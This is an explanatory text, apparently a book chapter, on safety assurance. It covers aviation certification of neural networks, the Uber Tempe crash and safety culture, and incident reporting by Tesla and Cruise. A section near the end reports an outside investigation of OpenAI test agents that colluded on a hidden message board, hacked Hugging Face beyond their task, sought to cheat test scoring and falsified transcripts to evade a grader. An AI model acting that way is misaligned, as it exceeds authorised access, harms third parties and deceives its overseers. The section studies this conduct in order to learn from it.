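DO-178C relies on strict development instead of setting a failure rate for software, because nobody could fly the 3 billion test hours needed to demonstrate one. If strict development no longer guarantees much about a learned component, neither it nor flight testing gives enough confidence at levels A and B.

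### Assurance of the data and the training

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training as well as in the code. Much of the work is the same as in AMLAS, the York method for learned components, but developers must also estimate how well the component will perform on new inputs. For example, a network that is wrong on 2% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images is probably wrong on 1.7% to 2.3% of similar images.

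Developers then have to show that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did in development, before the usual tests of the whole system. EASA also wants pilots to get explanations they can use, and investigators to get recorded data. At first, it will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and none in components at level A or B.

The FAA works case by case, using a document called an issue paper to agree with each applicant on what evidence will show that the system is safe. It wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, how much small changes in the input affect its output, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

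A joint committee of the industry standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE is trying to write one standard that both regulators can accept. The draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, also uses learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad model. But an assessor who tests the finished model also has to examine the process to know whether the developers trained on the test data.

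The committee's members, who include the regulators, have agreed to cover only levels C and D in the first version. Even so, its publication has been delayed from EUROCAE's original target of the end of 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, its half of the committee, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

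EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency proposed general specifications in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August.

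### Progress towards approval

The clearest progress so far is on a cockpit tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network and chose level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network meets the rules. This is an unusually easy case because the old algorithm can presumably supply a correct answer for any test input. No algorithm can supply such answers for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images.

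The Swiss company Daedalean built such a network to warn pilots of small aircraft about nearby traffic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve runway overrun alerts first, followed by traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approval by the end of 2025. But when EASA described its work on AI to other regulators in September 2026, it named no approved system.

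### Postponing duties or withholding approval

The two responses to missing standards burden different people. When an aviation standard is late, the manufacturer has to wait, as do the people its product might help, such as casualties a helicopter crew could find sooner in poor visibility. Under the AI Act, companies can keep selling while a standard is late, so the risk falls on the people their systems judge.

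The EU could not easily have required approval before use, as aviation does. Companies were already using AI to sort job applications, and a ban until the standards were ready would have stopped useful systems along with harmful ones. The EU could instead have started the duties on time without standards, leaving regulators and companies to agree on suitable evidence themselves. The FAA and Collins reached such an agreement, but it covered one low-risk product. Authorities that barely exist could not do the same for thousands of hiring and credit systems.

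Aviation regulators, however, separate uses by how much harm a failure could cause. They can gain experience with networks used for cruising altitudes before anyone relies on one to land an airliner. The EU gave all the listed uses the same 16 extra months. It could have kept the original date for the uses that can do the most harm, or for duties that depend less on standards, such as keeping technical documentation.

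Withholding approval also gives aviation manufacturers a reason to want their standard finished. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company that expects compliance to be expensive gains from every postponement, and industry experts help write the standards. But the aviation standard has still slipped by a year, so the difficulty of the work probably explains much of the delay.

Manufacturers already have reasons to underrate hazards, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, and aviation's limit on neural networks adds another. If a manufacturer rates a network's failure as major instead of hazardous, the network moves from level B to level C and becomes eligible for approval, so the regulator has to check the rating itself.

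## Safety culture and the power to stop a deployment

Regulators see only some of a company's safety decisions. The rest depend on its safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that decide how an organisation treats risk and bad news. An outsider cannot inspect people's values, but can check four things:

- who can halt a test or a release, and when someone last did
- what happened to the last few people who brought bad news
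- what managers earn bonuses for
- whether safety staff report to the people whose deadline is at stake

Uber's self-driving unit did badly on most of these points before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph along a lit road, with one operator behind the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

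| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
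| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking into the car's path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

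The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the car gave her no alert. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. In that situation the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

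The one-second delay probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. Based on the recorded speeds, braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to the low 30s mph. The looser limit that Uber adopted later would have reduced it to the low 20s, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

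The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham, a British research centre, recreated the situation on a test track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

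### One operator instead of two

The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

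People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to the driver and added a tablet to make note-taking easier. A second person could have spotted Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away.

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Checking would have taken little effort. Ten stills from random moments of the fatal trip would have had about a 98% chance of showing the operator looking down at least once. Uber had given this operator an award for professionalism,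 collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety, so the person in charge of the tests had to judge whether they were safe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes the values staff had to guide them, including "a bias for action and accountability". The NTSB concluded that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with inattention resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also blamed insufficient oversight by Arizona, whose committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

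### Reports of schedule pressure

The NTSB did not mention schedule pressure in any of its 19 findings. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars. This is a form of production pressure, but it does not show that managers were working to a deadline.

The evidence that Uber faced a deadline comes from the press, mainly The New York Times and Business Insider, which relied on internal documents and unnamed employees. Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit in April, and *Uber had issues prior to crash* (Autofile, 2018) describes "mounting pressure" to impress top executives. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the project, and its cars were struggling to average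 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo's averaged almost 5,600 (Jalopnik, *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*).

According to 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Business Insider's sources said that managers wanted a smoother ride for Khosrowshahi's visit, so engineers restricted hard braking. Uber told the NTSB that it did so because of false alarms. Both explanations may be true, because false alarms also make the ride jerky.

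The reports are less convincing about why Uber removed the second operator. 4brad links the decision to the visit, but Uber made the change about six months earlier, and training a new operator took only about three weeks. A wish to save on labour fits the timing better. With one operator per car, the same two people could cover twice as many miles, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a statement attached to the report that Uber thought the second operator was unnecessary because testing was going well. That is hard to reconcile with an intervention every 13 miles, or roughly every half hour on the Tempe route.

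At least one manager, Robbie Miller, objected. Five days before the crash, he emailed Uber executives that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed poorly trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He also proposed bringing back the second operator (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*). The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, or about two a month, so Miller was probably including minor damage and cars that people were driving by hand. Uber could not have hired and trained more operators in five days, but it could have paused the tests.

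### Safety management systems

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It put two operators in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own software no longer delayed hard braking or discarded an object's history. When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation was a necessary check, but it was weak evidence of general improvement because the engineers already knew the scenario.

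Uber also created a separate safety department and moved operator training there from the operations department. Any employee could then report a concern and request a halt to testing. The new department began building a safety management system, a set of standing procedures that the UN rules for automated driving now require. Safety management systems come from aviation and have four parts.

| Part | What it involves | What was wrong at Uber before the crash |
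|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Written procedures and responsibilities | No safety plan; drug-testing rules applied only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Finding hazards and choosing controls | Too few backups for software that might misjudge a pedestrian |
| Safety assurance | Checking that the controls work and looking for new risks | Supervisors rarely watched the camera footage |
| Safety promotion | Training and communication | The phone ban was in a general booklet that operators did not sign |

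Suppose Uber had used such a system when it considered removing the second operator. Under risk management, staff would have listed what the second operator contributed, including the deterrent effect of having a colleague in the next seat, and chosen another safeguard to replace it, such as the attention camera. For assurance, they would have measured how often lone operators looked away. The policy would have named someone to stop the tests if that rate exceeded a set limit.

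Uber expected to take four to five years to implement these procedures fully, but sold the unit to another developer, Aurora, in a deal it announced in December 2020. In April 2024, the NTSB closed its recommendation to complete the system, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### Does safety climate predict accidents?

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking workers about the safety climate, meaning how much priority they think their employer gives to safety. A typical question is whether managers would delay a job to fix a hazard.

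Workplaces with better safety climate scores tend to have fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found that, of the factors examined, the climate shared by a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Pooled correlations between climate and injuries mostly fall between −0.1 and −0.4. A correlation of −0.3 would mean that climate accounts for 9% of the variation in injury rates. About 60% of workplaces with below-average climate scores would then have above-average injury rates, compared with 40% of those with better scores. A climate survey could help an inspector decide where to look first, but it would be weak evidence of whether a particular workplace is safe.

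Injuries also affect safety climate, because workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to rate their employer's commitment to safety lower. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of Ethiopian construction workers, acknowledges that a survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two effects.

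Measuring safety climate before counting injuries helps show whether a poor climate causes them, but doesn't settle the question. If a factory has a dangerous machine, last year's injuries lower this year's climate score, and the same machine injures more people next year. The low score then predicts those injuries even though the poor climate didn't cause them. Researchers need to compare workplaces with similar past injuries and hazards, or improve the climate at randomly chosen workplaces and see whether injuries fall. The second approach requires knowing how to improve the climate, and *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) notes that the causes of a good climate are not well established.

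Even a survey that predicted everyday injuries might not predict disasters. BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Managers had treated that record as evidence that the plant was under control, although preventing falls has little to do with preventing explosions.

Uber's staff survey was similarly hard to interpret. Eight months after the crash, Eric Meyhofer, head of the self-driving unit, defended its culture by citing scores of 83% for trust and teamwork. A source for Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* said the 83% was actually for how employees felt about the company's commitment to safety. Uber had made real changes by then, but its cars had not resumed driving themselves on public roads, so the score could not show how staff would respond to the next deadline.

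### High reliability and normal accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. People in these high-reliability organisations treated small faults as warnings, trained constantly, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft that were in the air until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

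The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets separate faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for people to work out what is happening. A good culture makes such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, and additional safeguards may create new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

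The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the wrong alarm sounded at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them.

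But that history includes no accidental nuclear explosion, which supporters of the high-reliability view can cite as a success. Their evidence has a similar weakness, because they studied organisations that already had good records, and some of those may have been lucky. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it does not say how often accidents should happen. In both theories, however, a tight schedule makes accidents more likely, because it leaves less time for training and less slack for catching mistakes.

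The Tempe crash partly fits Perrow's account. Several choices, each made for a technical reason, such as delaying the brakes and turning off Volvo's system, left the car dependent on one person's attention. But the hazard was easy to foresee, because operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. A competent hazard analysis could have addressed it, so there is little reason to call this accident inevitable.

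### Protections against a deadline

Managers find it harder to lower a release standard if everyone agreed on it before seeing the results. In May 2020, NASA and SpaceX were about to launch astronauts from American soil for the first time in nine years, with the president there to watch. They called off the launch about 17 minutes before liftoff because the weather did not meet their lightning rules, and launched successfully three days later.

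Managers can evade such criteria by granting exceptions. In 1985 NASA made the erosion of the space shuttle's booster seals a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight up to Challenger's last. By then the damage seemed normal. Organisations can make this harder by requiring someone outside the project to approve each waiver and by letting waivers expire. A useful criterion for Uber would have been a minimum distance driven between serious interventions before anyone could remove the second operator.

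The US Navy created its SUBSAFE programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. A separate technical authority can veto designs, and the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among those it has accepted. Another group checks that the work complies. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, *Scorpion*, which was not certified under the programme. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE does not account for all of this unusually good record.

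A company can weaken a veto by cutting the reviewers' staff or by not telling them about a change. Boeing had not told the FAA about a change to MCAS when the agency let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. Some reviewers, such as OpenAI's internal safety group, can only make recommendations. Reviewers who do have a veto may use it too often if they are blamed for accidents but not for delays. Requiring them to give written reasons by a set date would reduce that risk.

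Since 2013, US rules have required offshore oil operators to give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger. This authority does little good if people are afraid to use it or don't recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon already had it under company policy in 2010, but the job continued despite abnormal pressure readings, and the rig exploded. An auditor should ask how often people have stopped work, and what happened to those who stopped it over a false alarm. If nobody has ever stopped work, it is more likely that staff don't trust the authority than that no danger arose.

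California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. The main protection covers staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on more general laws. An employer can also disguise retaliation as a reorganisation or a poor performance review. Protection alone would not have been enough at Uber, where Miller was able to send his warning to the right people but nobody had to answer it before the next test drive. For urgent warnings, a company could require a named manager either to pause the work or to sign a statement explaining why it is safe to continue.

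Managers have less reason to rush a release if their pay isn't tied to its date. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had previously counted for 75%. A company can easily undermine such a scheme by choosing undemanding measures, such as the share of staff who have completed a training course. Rewarding a low number of incidents also gives people a reason not to report them. Rewarding staff for finding and fixing hazards is safer, although they may then report trivial ones to reach a target. Managers who own shares still gain from early delivery, whatever the bonus rules are. A company can offset this by paying part of a bonus several years later and cancelling it if a serious fault emerges that the manager knew about at release.

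## Incident reporting and investigation

Reporting is only one of the steps needed to learn from an incident. Someone has to notice the event, preserve the records and report it to people who can investigate. Investigators then have to work out the causes and recommend changes, and someone has to check that the changes are made.

Avride, which tests driverless cars in Texas, went through most of these steps in 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the agency identified 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and opened an inquiry on 6 May. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. On 20 August NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, which the company was to update by the end of the month. One of the crashes happened in December 2025, so the fix came more than seven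 months later. A recall repairs only one company's vehicles. The company need not explain in its recall why its own tests missed the fault, which other developers would benefit most from knowing.

### How aviation investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the US, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can therefore criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department, as it did over the assumptions about pilot responses used in certifying the 737 MAX. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of civil lawsuits, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent, though prosecutors and victims' lawyers can still build their own cases.

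Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same spot six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it removes the names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The reports help identify hazards, but because they are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common those hazards are.

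Airliners must carry recorders, but a recording can be lost if nobody saves it. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. The recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, so it recorded over the event. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

The NTSB publishes its findings. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days, and the board tracks what happens to every recommendation. The manufacturer usually takes part in the investigation because it knows the product best. That gives the company some influence over what the investigation finds, so the NTSB needs enough expertise of its own to notice if the company leaves something out.

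### What an AI system has to record

To investigate an AI system, people need to know what information it had and what it did with it. Ideally, they should also be able to run it again. For each patient, the triage software from the earlier example would have to save:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and cut-offs
- the data it received, including which fields were empty
- the level it suggested and what the nurse saw on the screen
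- what the nurse did next, timed by the same clock as the hospital's other records

For an AI agent, which can act on other computer systems, the log should also include its instructions, its permissions and every action it took. The developer also has to keep old versions of the model so that investigators can test, for example, whether the software would have chosen a different level if the patient's blood pressure had been on record. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may answer differently each time, so investigators would have to repeat the request many times to see how often the error recurs.

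The system should not be able to change its own log, and the log must be kept long enough to be useful. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short for a hiring program, because rejected applicants may take years to discover that it treated a whole group unfairly. Keeping medical or job records longer creates a privacy risk, which the company can reduce by limiting who may open them.

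### Who has to report what

The table compares three reporting duties. Most of the American order on automated vehicles also applies to driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist; for driverless systems, also a vehicle towed away | 5 days | Most of the report |
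| NHTSA's crash order, driverless systems only | Lesser crashes, mostly with over $1,000 of damage | The 15th of the next month | Most of the report |
| FDA device reports | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | An edited version in a public database |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for infrastructure and widespread breaches | No public database required |

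NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, lets companies ask to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the description of the crash. An outsider would need all three to find out whether an update had caused a series of crashes.

The 2025 amendment also ended the requirement to report crashes in which a car using driver assistance had to be towed but nothing more serious happened. Consumer Reports criticised this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. If such a car drives into a ditch without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash.

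In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects adding near misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency estimates the current burden at 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs across the industry, so there seems to be room for a little more. NHTSA has a better argument for ignoring minor scrapes, which it says seldom give it anything to act on. But a car that passes a child at 30 mph with a few inches to spare causes no damage, and the agency would want to know about it. It is hard to write a definition that covers such events without also bringing in too many reports of hard braking.

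The FDA's rule on malfunctions covers some near misses but is hard to apply to machine learning. A model designed to catch 95% of critically ill patients will miss some even when it works as intended, so its maker can argue that a single miss is not a malfunction. The maker may still have to report the case if the patient was seriously harmed. American hospitals must also report deaths linked to a device, so the FDA does not rely only on the maker for reports.

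Article 73 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the maker may not change the system in a way that could hide the causes. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. Article 73 will have little effect until the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

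### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day a company receives "notice" of it. The order defines notice broadly, to include news stories, lawsuits and claims the company has not verified. Even so, a company that is slow to find out about crashes can report them months later and still argue that it met the deadline.

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla being notified of the crash, and many arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

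NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists about 120 crash reports that Tesla may have filed late. The agency asked when Tesla first learned of each crash and which outages since August 2021 had affected its reporting. It had also received information about crashes, described in customers' claims, that Tesla might never have reported. In a revised letter two weeks later, NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper article. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome.

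Tesla's explanation may be true, but it would mean that the company's own engineers were also missing these crashes when they monitored the software. Suppose an update causes ten similar crashes a month, and NHTSA would investigate after ten reports. If reports arrived within five days, the investigation would start after about five weeks. If they arrived six months late, nearly 60 more crashes would happen before it started.

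### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that she was underneath.

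More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The briefing teams planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself".

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging; a full copy later that day | The dragging, in the briefing and in written reports that day and ten days later |
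| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Disputed: the full video according to Cruise, only part of it according to the department | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging | Nothing important, by Cruise's account |
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | The dragging |

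The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped operating across the country. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's staff, according to Fortune (2024).

The day after the suspension, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what Cruise had told officials. The firm had unlimited access, collected over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its report, which Cruise (2024) made public, found that the employees had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the full video, but criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Quinn Emanuel was investigating its own clients and interviewed no regulators. It could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles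 saw, and it left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers.

Cruise later admitted to a crime that fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's finding of good intentions. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a charge of providing NHTSA with a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report and the finding concerned the meetings, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video on the same day, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the dragging. But it left the dragging out of the report, where one more sentence would have disclosed it.

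Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to three years of conditions, including a safety compliance programme. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). A state commission that could have imposed another $1.5 million settled for $112,500. These sums were small compared with the cost of losing the permit. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

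The evidence on pressure mostly concerns Cruise's reputation. Early news stories wrongly said that its car had caused the first collision, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting this error. The leaders told everyone about the hit-and-run driver but omitted what their car did afterwards. They had reason to worry about public opinion, because California had let Cruise expand its paid service in August and asked it to halve its fleet a week later, after other crashes. The review's main findings do not connect the omissions to a launch date or a sales target. Luu, who published a condensed version of the review, considers this behaviour normal for technology companies and thinks Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, AI developers may need to change some ordinary habits before they can report incidents as airlines do.

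### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

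For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, they could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report disclosing it, and they stated that it had not.

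The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although their reasoning showed they knew it was outside their task. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and wanted to find out how OpenAI scored it so they could cheat. They believed an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so some worked on falsifying them. OpenAI used no such grader. The investigators found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and all the entries were small and obvious.

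The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts did not record when each action took place. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their evidence.

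There had also been a near miss. In late June, agents were already leaving one another messages on an internal system. OpenAI began a security investigation after an outage on 4 July. Two days later it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages, and the day after that it let the experiments restart. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards or repairs were adequate.

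Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the report, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. Cruise's lawyers had much freer access than METR did, but Cruise, the company under investigation, was paying them.

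### Asking why each safeguard failed

Nancy Leveson, who created STPA, also developed a method for investigating accidents called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Investigators establish what happened and draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from the software to the regulator. For each one, they ask what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for causes that affected several safeguards at once, such as poor communication or a tight budget, and recommend changes.

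Suppose a patient with a torn aorta dies in the waiting room after the triage software suggested level 4.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It rated a record that had no blood pressure reading | The developer had programmed it to fill gaps with average values |
| Nurse | She accepted level 4 | Her screen did not show that a reading was missing, and 14 people were waiting |
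| Hospital managers | They had ended hourly checks on waiting patients | They had counted those hours as a saving when they bought the software |
| Developer | It had put off tests on incomplete records until after the launch | The trial hospital's records had few gaps, and the date was fixed |

An inquiry looking for human error might examine only the nurse's actions and recommend more training. Investigators using CAST would also see that the developer was relying on the nurse to catch errors while the hospital was relying on the software. They might recommend showing missing readings on the screen, restoring the hourly checks, and requiring the tests on incomplete records before release.

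CAST does not measure how much each cause contributed, and two teams using it may reach different conclusions from the same facts. Researchers often compare investigation methods by counting the causes each one finds, which does not show whether the resulting recommendations prevent accidents. A long list of causes can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, though assigning responsibility is mainly a job for the courts.

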